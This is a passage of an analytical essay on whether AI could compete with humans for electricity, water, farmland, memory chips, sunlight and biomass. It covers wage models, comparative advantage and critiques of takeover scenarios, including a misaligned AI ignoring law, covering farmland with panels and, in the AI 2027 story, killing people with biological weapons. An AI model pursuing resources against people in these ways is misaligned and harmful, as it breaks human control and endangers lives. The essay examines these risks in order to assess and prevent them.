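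Monitoring Analytics makes such estimates by running alternative scenarios of the auction, according to RTO Insider. These estimates are better evidence than a share of consumption because they compare what people paid with what they would have paid otherwise. The effect is so large because the last few plants needed set the price that every plant in the auction receives. When spare capacity is scarce, a modest increase in demand raises the price of all capacity.

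Bowring's figures, though, cover data centres of every kind, including many that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the cost came from data centres that nobody had built, according to Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction*. RTO Insider warns that most current requests for grid connections may never lead to a working site. Customers are therefore paying partly for forecast demand. They also don't pay the whole $16.4 billion, because some suppliers own power plants or have contracts at other prices.

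According to Monitoring Analytics, data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price in 2026 up to July through capacity charges alone. Utility Dive (2026) reports that this was 9 percent of the price. At that rate, a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more annually if its supplier passed on the full amount.

PJM's customers may also get less reliable power. The two auctions before July's fell short of the target for reserve capacity, the first by about 210 megawatts and the second by about 6,520. Monitoring Analytics blamed the shortfalls mainly on data centres (Utility Dive).

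Data centres do not have to raise electricity prices. On a grid with spare capacity, their steady demand spreads the fixed cost of plants and wires over more units of electricity, which the IEA compares to regular airline passengers filling planes and lowering the average fare. Data centres can also pay for new supply. The IEA thinks they could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries and 15 to 27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired generation by 2030. But a company that builds its own gas plant has to queue with other buyers for turbines, and turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025.

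How quickly electricity supply responds to demand varies by region. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that the grid operator PJM expects its summer peak demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, while constraints outside the market hold back new plants. High prices can't attract much new supply if developers can't build it in time.

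### Water withdrawn and water consumed

A data centre withdraws water from a river, an aquifer or the public supply, and consumes the part it doesn't return, mostly by evaporating it. The median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's collection withdraws about 460,000 litres a day. A typical site consumes 74 percent of what it withdraws, so about 340,000 of those litres are lost to other users in the river basin. Customers of American public water supplies consume only about 12 percent on average, because most of what goes down a drain returns to a river. Replacing homes with a data centre that withdraws the same amount would leave much less water downstream.

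On the day it uses the most water, the data centre can need 3 to 30 times its daily average, compared with less than 3 times for a hospital. That day is usually one of the hottest of the year. A town has to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for the peak. Cooley and Shimabuku found that 76 percent of the water withdrawn was fit to drink.

Most of the water consumed for data centres is used off site. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate in the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. Other estimates of the ratio of water used for electricity to water used on site go as low as 2.4 to 1. Making the chips also takes water, a third category that Masanet calls embodied use.

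All these estimates are rough. Masanet shows that how analysts design a study can change the US estimate about 24-fold. Many of the 31 studies he reviewed are unclear about how they treat hydropower, whose reservoirs lose a lot of water to evaporation.

By any of these estimates, data centres use a small share of the country's water. Irrigation on American farms consumes roughly 100 trillion litres a year, more than a hundred times the direct and indirect figures of Shehabi and colleagues combined. Solar panels and wind turbines use little water, so a dry-cooled data centre that ran on them would hardly compete for it. But Cooley and Shimabuku cite an analysis which found that two-thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, and they infer that water has not been a major factor in choosing sites.

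### Farmland

*The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace et al., 2026) finds from satellite images that nearly one in five data centres operating in late 2026 stands on land that was farmed or ranched in 2008. More than a third of those planned or under construction displace farmland. The figure for existing sites doesn't show that data centres caused the loss, since some of that land may have been used for warehouses or housing plots first. The figure for planned sites is more direct evidence that data centres compete with farming for land.

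Data centres threaten tens of thousands of acres of American farmland, at most about a hundredth of one percent of the total. American farms had about 874 million acres in 2025 and lost 2.5 million that year, according to USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026). Munch, an economist at the American Farm Bureau, argues in *Ground Shift* that the country faces no sudden "farmland cliff". Between 2017 and 2022, 687,000 acres of cropland went to development of every kind, while more than eight times as much became pasture.

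Generating electricity for data centres takes far more land than housing the computers. *Environmental Cost of Artificial Intelligence*, from the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), projects that the world's data centres will have a land footprint of over 14,500 square kilometres, or about 3.6 million acres, by 2030. Solar farms had taken an estimated 1.5 million acres of farmland by 2024 (The Texas Tribune, 2026), though most of their power goes to customers other than data centres. If demand for power kept growing, solar developers and farmers could end up competing for the same fields.

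Munch accepts that a small national loss can matter a lot in one county or irrigation district. A rancher whose land looks out on a Google construction site told The Texas Tribune that ranchers "can't compete with that". Other landowners want to sell to developers, though some 500 jurisdictions have adopted moratoriums on data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Ex-farm bureau chief invites AI data center developers to buy his land* describes one landowner who argues that a blocked $6.3 billion project will move to willing neighbours. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* explains that American tax law lets a farmer defer tax on such a sale by buying farmland elsewhere, which may push up prices there, but it gives no estimate of any increase.

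### Memory chips

AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and the companies that make it also supply memory for phones and computers. Manufacturers have shifted capacity towards data centres because they pay more, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn PC prices could rise even more in 2026*, which cites the market researcher IDC. In its latest forecast, IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 3, 2026). IDC also estimates, according to the same article, that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity.

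IDC's forecast has worsened over the year. Earlier in 2026, Reuters reported that IDC expected phone prices to rise 14 percent, to an average of $523, and memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027. By August, IDC's Popal (2026) expected supply to stabilise in 2028. The poorest buyers lose most. In its December forecast, reported by Android Authority, IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

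AI clearly contributes to this, but the 29 percent in IDC's December forecast may overstate what it adds to the price of any one phone. Memory makes up 10 to 20 percent of the cost of building a phone, so it would have to become roughly two and a half to four times as expensive to raise that cost by 29 percent on its own. The average price also rises when manufacturers stop making cheap phones and sell more expensive ones instead. The forecast may also understate AI's effect, because some buyers will pay the old price for a phone with less memory. IDC (2026) expected in February that a phone that used to come with 12 gigabytes of working memory might now come with 8. IDC's estimate that AI takes about half of memory capacity is weaker evidence than Monitoring Analytics' scenarios, because it doesn't show what phones would have cost without AI.

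### Which inputs people share

| Input | What people need it for | How far supply can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Pumping water, running hospitals, heating and cooling homes | A great deal, but new plants and grid connections take years |
| Fresh water | Drinking, washing, growing crops | Little within one river basin, though waste water, seawater or dry cooling can replace some of it |
| Farmland | Food | Very little, though data centres can also use poor land |
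| Memory chips | Phones and computers | Substantially, once manufacturers add factories |
| AI processors | Almost nothing outside data centres | Smith and colleagues expect annual shipments to rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030 |

The bottom row fits the objection best, because nobody goes hungry or thirsty when a company buys another million AI processors. But every processor depends on the inputs higher up the table, because chip factories and data centres both use electricity and water.

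For inputs whose supply can grow, the speed of AI's growth has mattered more than its size. Data centres used less than 5 percent of American electricity in 2024, yet they could raise capacity charges by billions of dollars because they were growing faster than anyone could build power plants. Memory chips for phones are scarce for the same reason. If data centres grew slowly, suppliers could keep up and the price effects might largely disappear. At the rate the IEA expects, data centres' consumption doubles about every five years and would equal all the energy humanity uses now in about 44 years. An industry that could build its own factories and power plants might grow much faster, and its demand could outgrow the supply of many more things people need.

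People also have legal protection against today's data centres. Regulators capped PJM's price, local governments can refuse permits, and a farmer can decline to sell. White and colleagues explain that in states such as Virginia, regulators can decide whether all electricity customers or only some pay for the new plants and lines. These protections work because the companies that own the machines obey the law, but a misaligned AI might have no reason to obey it once it could get what it wanted by other means.

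## Land and sunlight for food or for solar panels

An AI with no use for crops could still want farmland for solar panels, which usually shade out the crops beneath them. How much it would want the land depends on how much more energy the land yields with panels than with crops.

### The yield of a square metre

Leger, Matassa and colleagues (2021), in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently*, calculated the food energy in the edible part of nine major crops. Maize yields 2,640 kilocalories (about 3.1 kilowatt-hours) per square metre a year, wheat 1,390 kilocalories, and sugar beet, the highest of the nine, 4,520.

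Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured the areas of 736 American solar farms from satellite images and compared them with the farms' output. By 2019, the median farm with fixed panels generated 110 kilowatt-hours per square metre of land a year, and the median farm with panels that follow the Sun generated 97. At roughly 100 kilowatt-hours per square metre, a solar farm yields about 32 times as much energy as the same area of maize, 62 times as much as wheat and 19 times as much as sugar beet.

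A good panel turns about 20 percent of the light that hits it into electricity. Leger and colleagues estimate that a whole solar farm converts only 4.1 to 5.6 percent of the light that falls on its site, because of gaps between the rows and losses from dust, heat and electronics. Where land gets 1,700 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, maize stores less than 0.2 percent of that energy in its grain. Crops miss much of the year's light because they grow for only part of it, and people can't eat most of the plant.

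People could use electricity from solar panels to make food. Leger and colleagues analyse a process in which solar power extracts carbon dioxide from the air and splits water to make hydrogen. Bacteria grow on the two gases, and a factory separates out their protein. One hectare of panels could supply enough protein for more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans supplies enough for 40. The estimate relies partly on laboratory results and leaves out the energy needed to build the factories.

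The best of these processes turn about 8 percent of the electricity into food energy for humans. Supplying the 100 watts a human body runs on would therefore take about 1.2 kilowatts of electricity, roughly what one of the most powerful AI processors draws. This compares only energy, since nobody could live on protein alone. Growing food without fields would leave people competing for electricity instead of farmland.

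### How far the deserts would go

Eight billion people eating 2,100 kilocalories a day could live on 2.3 million square kilometres of maize, or 4.4 million of wheat. Cropland actually covers about 16 million square kilometres, and cropland and pasture together cover more than a third of all land, because people also raise animals, waste food and grow cotton and fuel.

Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) puts world electricity demand in 2025 at 31,779 terawatt-hours, using data from the think tank Ember. This is higher than the IEA's consumption figure, probably because it includes power lost on the way to customers. The table shows how much land solar farms would need to generate that amount and multiples of it. The areas given for deserts, cropland and all land are rounded, and estimates of desert area vary with how "desert" is defined.

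| Area | Million square kilometres | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Panels for present electricity use | 0.32 | 0.2% |
| Maize to feed everyone | 2.3 | 1.6% |
| Panels for 10 times present use | 3.2 | 2% |
| The Sahara | 9 | 6% |
| All present cropland | 16 | 11% |
| All deserts outside the polar regions | 20 | 13% |
| Panels for 100 times present use | 32 | 21% |
| All land | 149 | 100% |
| Panels for 1,000 times present use | 318 | 213% |

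At ten times present use, the panels would fit into about a third of the Sahara. There is no physical shortage of land, so today's disputes over solar farms on farmland are about cost and convenience. At a hundred times present use, the panels would fill every desert plus an area equal to three-quarters of all cropland. At a thousand times, they would need more than twice Earth's land area.

These areas include only the ground that the panels and their equipment occupy, which was 69 percent of the leased site at one Nevada plant that Bolinger and Bolinger examined. However, the energy that a new solar farm generated per acre rose by 25 to 33 percent from 2011 to 2019. Leger and colleagues cite a theoretical limit of 68 percent for the efficiency of panels in ordinary sunlight. If an AI covered sunny ground with an unbroken sheet of such panels, it could generate a thousand times today's electricity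 on 23 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of the deserts. Each square kilometre would generate nearly 14 times as much as today's solar farms do, but an industry that kept doubling would use up that improvement in fewer than four doublings.

With today's technology, solar panels would fill the deserts after electricity use doubled about six times, and all land after fewer than nine doublings. World electricity demand grew by 2.8 percent in 2025. At that rate it doubles every 25 years, so filling the deserts would take about 150 years. If a machine industry made electricity use double every year, panels would fill the deserts in about six years and all other land less than three years later.

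### Rent, wages and the price of food

Machines could affect farming by raising the price of land long before they had covered every desert. Suppose electricity sells for 3 cents a kilowatt-hour and maize for 18 cents a kilogram. A square metre of panels then earns $3 a year, and a square metre of maize about 13 cents. If the panels, wiring and upkeep cost $2.80 a year, a solar company can offer up to 20 cents in rent. A farmer who spends 9 cents on seed, fertiliser and machinery can offer only 4, so the company outbids the farmer. If robots then cut the company's costs other than rent by 10 percent, it could offer 48 cents, which would make farmland more expensive.

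Most farmers keep their fields today because demand for solar power is limited. Each new solar farm lowers the midday price of electricity, until building more is no longer profitable. An AI that could turn any amount of power into something it valued would remove that limit.

Economists call an input such as land a fixed factor, because nobody can make more of it when its price rises. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has studied what happens when people and machines both depend on one. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats them as two populations that each supply labour and each "absorb" part of the economy's output to maintain themselves and multiply. He told Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* that "humans consume food and machines absorb electricity", but that the economic function is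 the same. His model has this form:

*X*ʰ + *X*ᵐ = *F*(*A*ʰ*L*ʰ, *A*ᵐ*L*ᵐ, *T*)

*X*ʰ and *X*ᵐ are what humans and machines absorb, *L* is the labour each supplies, *A* is how productive that labour is, and *T* is the fixed factor, such as land or energy. *F* gives the output that the three inputs produce together.

If machines are unproductive, each one uses more than it adds, so an economy with more machines can support fewer people. More productive machines add more than they use, so they can support a larger human population. But with *T* fixed, each further machine adds less than the one before, and past some number, extra machines again leave less for people. Korinek's model doesn't determine how much people and machines each end up with, which depends on who controls the resources, whether through property and saving or through manipulation and force.

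In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek explains that before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, labour was plentiful, and most workers earned barely enough to eat. Machines then multiplied faster than people, labour became the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI makes labour as easy to reproduce as machines, workers lose the scarcity that made them valuable. He doesn't know what the next bottleneck would be, but mentions energy and certain rare earths as candidates.

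Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *Y* is output, *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and tools, and *W* is land. The exponents are the shares of income that go to workers, owners of capital and landowners. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output. Barnett defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do any job a person can, so every AI worker counts towards *L*. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *m* while land and technology stay the same, output grows by a factor of *m*¹⁻ᶜ and wages fall by a factor of *m*ᶜ.

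Wages may fall only slightly. Eden and Kuruc find that all natural resources, including cropland, account for only a few percent of the world's income, and this share has not been growing. With *c* at 5 percent, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital lowers wages by only 29 percent. Cutting wages to a tenth would take a 10²⁰-fold increase, which is absurd. Judged by wages alone, Barnett's argument holds only if landowners' share of income becomes far larger than it is now.

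But workers also have to buy food, and whether they can afford it depends on rent. In the same example, output grows 708-fold and the rent on each hectare grows with it. Measured in hours of work, land becomes a thousand times more expensive, whatever the value of *c*. If the land that grows a worker's food costs 1 percent of her wage today, it would cost ten times her wage after the increase. The low share in Eden and Kuruc's data would not prevent this. In the past, rents could rise along with output without starving anyone because wages also rose and crop yields improved.

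Maize grown on 290 square metres of land could feed one person. Solar panels on the same land would generate an average of 3.3 kilowatts, enough to run two or three top AI processors. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, predicts that wages will converge on the value of the computing resources needed to do the same work. If one processor could do a person's job, that person could not outbid the machines for the land unless the panels and processors were expensive.

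Barnett thinks better technology may well keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but that it must eventually run into physical limits. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live, within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The limits he describes support the 100-year forecast better than the 20-year one, since he also believes they are far away.

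No forecast on this scale applies to the next few years. In the most extreme case that Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* considers for 2030, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, and other wages grow faster than they would without it. But rising wages would not show that people were safe, because in one of Korinek's simulations wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then collapse.

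### Comparative advantage and the horses

A common reply is that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both can gain from trade when each does more of the work for which it gives up the least other output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia makes both products faster. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

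The principle guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but not that either earns enough to live on. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 1,000 letters or check photographs of 100 roofs for damage, using one kilowatt-hour either way, while a person can write 2 letters or check one roof. In the time it takes to check a roof, the machine could write 10 letters and the person only 2, so the person should check roofs. But the machine's owner won't give more than 10 letters for each roof checked. If power is the only thing limiting the number of machines, 10 letters are worth a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. After ten hours the person has earned at most a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, while a day's food contains 2.4.

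The result changes if the machines are short of something that people don't need. Suppose AI processors are so scarce that an hour on the machine costs $10, while food stays as cheap as it is now. Checking ten roofs is then worth up to $1, which buys several days' worth of maize. Comparative advantage could support people quite well while chips are the bottleneck, but it would not support them if the bottleneck became land or power.

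Yudkowsky's other example is the horse. Comparative advantage did not stop people from sending horses to glue factories once they had cars, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the price of its hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The comparison works for wages but is weaker for people's lives as a whole. Unlike horses, people can vote and buy shares in companies, and they start out owning nearly everything, including the land that grows their food.

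Barnett says he is not predicting starvation, because people can live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, since people also earn income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating labour, so they have a commercial interest in this view. But their economic argument is reasonable for anyone who has investments. In Barnett's formula, total income from capital grows as fast as rents, so a person who held a constant fraction of the world's capital could keep renting the same field.

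To keep a constant fraction, people would have to reinvest most of the income while everything else grew a thousandfold. People who spent their dividends on food would fall behind AIs that spent nothing on themselves, and Korinek lists greater patience among the reasons why machines might accumulate resources. People with no investments would have nothing to fall back on. Korinek suggests regular subsistence incomes, or a "human reservation" in which people hold restricted rights to property. If today's cropland were divided equally, each person would get about 2,000 square metres, seven times what a person needs if it grows maize. If nobody could sell their share, people would not lose it to rising rents.

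### Two scenarios in which machines run out of room

Two published scenarios describe what might happen if such protections failed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends it. Its stories are meant as possibilities to prevent, not as predictions. In the story where nobody intends it, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots enter the workforce as legal persons and soon become the main producers and consumers and a majority of voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest but lack the money and votes to stop it. Machines kill the violent protesters as pests, and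 most of the others starve within a few years of the end of farming.

Critch and Tsimerman's story doesn't require machines to hate people or, until the protests, anyone to break the law. Land goes to the highest bidders, which are machines that don't need food. This makes it much less reassuring to reply that property law will hold, because in the story it does hold and people still lose their food. The dates are much less convincing, since covering an area equal to all cropland with panels would generate about 50 times the world's present electricity. Critch and Tsimerman also don't explain why machines would abandon farming everywhere while there was still empty desert.

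In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy speeds it up. By early 2030 it has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months the AI in charge builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that humans are too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons.

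In this version nobody starves, but the shortage of land gives the AI a motive to kill people. Farmland is among the last places it wants. The scenario's speed is again doubtful. Panels on a tenth of the ocean would generate about 110 times the world's present electricity. To grow from 1 percent of present electricity use to that level in two years, a robot economy would have to double about every two months. The scenario suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, but it puts the 2028 figure at about a year.

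### An "AI treeline", the sea and other sources of power

The Italian chemist Ugo Bardi reaches a gentler conclusion in *The Limits to AIs*, although he starts from the harsh rule that two species that depend on the same limiting resource can't coexist indefinitely, which biologists call competitive exclusion. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Bardi thinks the other human species of 50,000 years ago, such as the Neanderthals, disappeared because they lived too much as our ancestors did, while chimpanzees survived because they lived differently. Since AIs would want sunlight and could use it more efficiently than farmers, people risk being "paneled out".

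Bardi's "AI treeline" depends on competitive exclusion applying only where both sides need the same resource in the same place. He expects AIs to concentrate on deserts and then on space, and puts 30 to 40 percent of the world's ice-free land on the human side of the line. People would keep that land, but they would have fewer minerals, simpler technology and a smaller population.

Bardi admits that AIs could put panels on the human side too. Even if that land yielded half as much power as other land, it would generate about 70 times the world's present electricity. An AI that wanted ever more power would use that land unless the panels cost more than their power was worth or were needed elsewhere.

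Deserts also have a smaller advantage over farmland than they seem to. Leger and colleagues found that solar farms in sunnier places convert a smaller share of the light, perhaps because panels work less well when hot. By their fitted line, a site with 2.5 times as much sunlight as a cloudy one generates only about 40 percent more electricity. Layout may explain part of this. Bolinger and Bolinger show that American solar farms in sunny places more often have panels that turn with the Sun, which need wider gaps between the rows. An AI that was short of desert could put the rows closer together. Even so, flat farmland that already has roads and power lines could be worth using before the more remote deserts are full.

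The sea has almost two and a half times the area of the land, and nobody farms most of it. Panels at sea would be more expensive because they would have to withstand salt and storms, but using them might delay a shortage of land by one or two doublings.

Panels are also only one way to generate electricity. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) shows that coal supplied 33 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, while solar power supplied about 9 percent. Nuclear power needs far less land than either solar farms or crops. A one-gigawatt reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, and its site might take up 3 square kilometres. Generating a hundred times as much electricity as today would take about 400,000 such reactors. They would occupy 1.2 million square kilometres, less than a twelfth of today's cropland, so the limits would be fuel and heat rather than land.

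Solar power in orbit would need hardly any land, so an AI with cheap launches and factories in orbit would have little need to put solar panels on wheat fields. But if its industry on the ground doubled every year, it would have only about six years to develop those launches and factories before its solar panels filled the deserts.

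## Living matter and human bodies as fuel and raw material

Besides taking land for solar panels, an AI could use living things, including human bodies. The best-known statement of this idea is in Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006). He wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The final version (Yudkowsky, 2008) appeared in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

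The idea that an AI might kill people for their atoms dates back to at least March 1999, when Billy Brown doubted on an email list that a superintelligence would care about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, asked why it wouldn't, and wrote that we could all be dead if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them. Brown (1999) answered two days later that such a mind would invent its own ethics long before then. Yudkowsky later restated Bostrom's point in a challenge to an economist, which Caplan (2016) printed and answered. Yudkowsky argued that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for an AI that makes paperclips, because it could have made paperclips from you.

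In the 2006 chapter, the sentence follows a description of an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the Solar System, and people would die unless its goals took account of them. In that setting, the AI would use a person's atoms along with all other matter, not because they have special value. Quoted alone, the sentence can suggest that human bodies are worth harvesting, which is a different claim that anybody can check with arithmetic. A body could be useful as fuel, building material or a source of information.

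### The energy in living things

Biomass is the matter of living things, which biologists often measure in tonnes of carbon because water content varies so much. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) uses hundreds of studies to estimate the biomass of every kingdom of life. The estimated total is 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. Plants hold 450 billion tonnes of this, bacteria 70 billion and humans 0.06 billion.

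Dry biomass weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, so all life on Earth has a dry mass of about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Dry wood releases 19 million joules per kilogram when it burns. If the rest of life is similar, burning all of it would release about 2.1 × 10^22 joules.

Human bodies contain more fat than trees do, and so more energy per kilogram. Bar-On and colleagues use an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. Suppose 30 kilograms of this is water, 9 fat and 8 protein. At 39 million joules per kilogram of fat and 18 million per kilogram of protein, one body holds about 500 million joules, or 140 kilowatt-hours. Eight billion bodies hold 4 × 10^18 joules. The table shows how long these stocks would last if an industry could use all their energy.

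| Rate of use | Watts | All living matter | All human bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present world energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 33 years | 2.3 days |
| Intercepted sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1.4 days | 24 seconds |
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 55 millionths of a second | 11 billionths of a second |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on an older estimate by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he multiplied 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre of land by 10 million joules per kilogram. This gives 10^8 joules of chemical energy per square metre, about ten times a day's sunlight. The newer census supports his result, since its 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land works out to 6.3 kilograms of dry matter per square metre, or 1.2 × 10^8 joules.

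In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. He adds that he has not done the calculation for years, but his estimate is about right. The ratio is about twelve using Freitas's figure for sunlight, and about seven on the sunny ground that suits solar farms.

Freitas's total for the whole biosphere, about 10^23 joules, is nearly five times too high. He started from twice as much carbon as the 2018 census found, and he applied the energy content of dry wood to a mass that included water.

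The factor of ten matters less than it seems to, because a forest can be burned only once, while sunlight arrives every day. The factor also applies only to land. The oceans contain little living matter, and air and clouds keep about half of the sunlight Earth intercepts from reaching the ground, so the planet's whole stock of living matter holds only as much energy as 1.4 days of intercepted sunlight. Plants would need about five years to regrow that stock.

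### What is left after drying and burning

An AI could not use all of this energy. Around 90 percent of bacterial matter lies deep underground, mostly in aquifers and below the seafloor, and much plant matter is roots. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living matter above ground contains 320 billion tonnes of carbon. Fresh wood contains roughly as much water as dry matter, and evaporating that water takes about 13 percent of the heat from burning the wood. An efficient steam power station turns perhaps 40 percent of the remaining heat into electricity. Felling and hauling the wood would use a few percent more.

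By these figures, burning everything above ground would generate about 1.2 million terawatt-hours, enough to supply the world's electricity for 38 years at the present rate. Averaged over all land, this is about 8 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A solar farm generates that much in a month and runs for decades. An AI that wanted to cover a forest with panels might well burn the trees as it cleared them, but this would add only one month's worth of electricity to the site's output.

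A human body would yield about 48 kilowatt-hours of electricity after drying, or what one square metre of solar farm generates in six months. All eight billion bodies together would yield some 380 terawatt-hours, less than the world's data centres used in 2025. People would also be harder to collect than trees because they run away and fight back. If a machine drawing one kilowatt needed more than two days to find, catch and process each person, the AI would use more energy than it gained.

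Better technology would change little. Fusion reactors could get far more energy from the heavy hydrogen in a body's water than a furnace gets from its fat. But the oceans hold about four billion times as much hydrogen as all human bodies do, and seawater is easier to collect. If a technology could turn any matter into energy, a human body would yield no more than an equal weight of gravel.

### Machines that could eat the biosphere

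Freitas studied a more direct use of living matter, by robots too small to see that would make copies of themselves out of whatever they landed on. Nobody has built such robots. He calls their consumption of all surface life "global ecophagy", though people usually call it the grey goo problem. Living matter would suit these robots unusually well because it supplies both the carbon and the energy they need to build copies, while ordinary rock has very little of either.

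Freitas supposes a robot of 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed them down, one robot's descendants could convert the biosphere into more robots in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. But robots drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world from one place, although an attacker could avoid this delay by releasing them in many places at once. Shortages of particular elements could also slow copying. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur was the scarcest element and might make copying up to 41 times slower.

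Energy is a more serious obstacle. Freitas expects that making a kilogram of such machines would take about 100 million joules, while a kilogram of dry wood supplies 19 million. The machines would have to burn about five kilograms of wood for every kilogram they added, so most of the carbon they consumed would end up in the air as carbon dioxide. Freitas concludes that they might be unable to turn all living matter into more machines on chemical energy alone. In theory the energy needed could fall to 0.1 million joules per kilogram, but no known design comes close. Living things use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

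All this energy ends up as heat. Freitas calculates that robots would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they kept the warming to about 4°C. Faster robots would give off more heat and be easier to detect. The 2018 census found half as much carbon as he assumed, which cuts the time to about 10 months. He wanted to show that a watchful society would have time to respond. His numbers support that if the society's defences are about as capable as the robots, but less so if the robots belong to an AI that has already disabled those defences.

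This is the only scenario in which an AI's machines might consume human bodies. Those bodies would add almost nothing to the supply, since they hold about one nine-thousandth of the carbon in living things. But a machine that can digest wood, grass and cattle could probably digest people too, and would kill them unless it was designed to tell the difference. If it spared people but consumed all other living matter, they would soon starve.

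### Atoms for chips and machines

The next table compares the composition of the human body and the Earth's crust by weight. The first five rows follow Freitas, and the figures for iron and copper are rounded textbook values.

| Element | Human body (%) | Earth's crust (%) | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 61 | 47 | Rock, water and air |
| Carbon | 23 | 0.03 | Coal, which is mostly carbon |
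| Hydrogen | 10 | 0.14 | Water |
| Phosphorus | 0.7 | 0.12 | Phosphate rock, with about 13 percent |
| Silicon | 0.03 | 28 | Sand |
| Iron | 0.006 | 5 | Iron ore, often more than half iron |
| Copper | 0.0001 | 0.006 | Copper ore, with about 0.5 percent |

Today's machines are made largely of elements that human bodies contain little of. Chips need silicon, wiring needs copper, and frames and motors need iron and aluminium. Aluminium makes up 8 percent of the Earth's crust but is almost absent from the body. The iron in all human bodies combined comes to about 24,000 tonnes, and the world's steelworks produce that much metal in seven minutes.

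Carbon is the element that life concentrates most usefully. It is about 700 times as abundant in a body as in average rock, and unlike the carbon in carbon dioxide or limestone, it still holds chemical energy. It might be useful to an industry that built with diamond or carbon fibre, but living things hold a small share of the supply. The air contains about 900 billion tonnes of carbon, while living things contain 550 billion. Freitas lists 10,000 to 20,000 billion tonnes in coal, 38,000 billion dissolved in the sea and about 10 million billion in the crust. Coal also burns, and it is dry and lies in thick seams.

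Phosphorus is about six times as concentrated in living things as in rock, but people mine as much of it in a month as all human bodies contain. Living things also concentrate nitrogen, though it makes up nearly four-fifths of the air.

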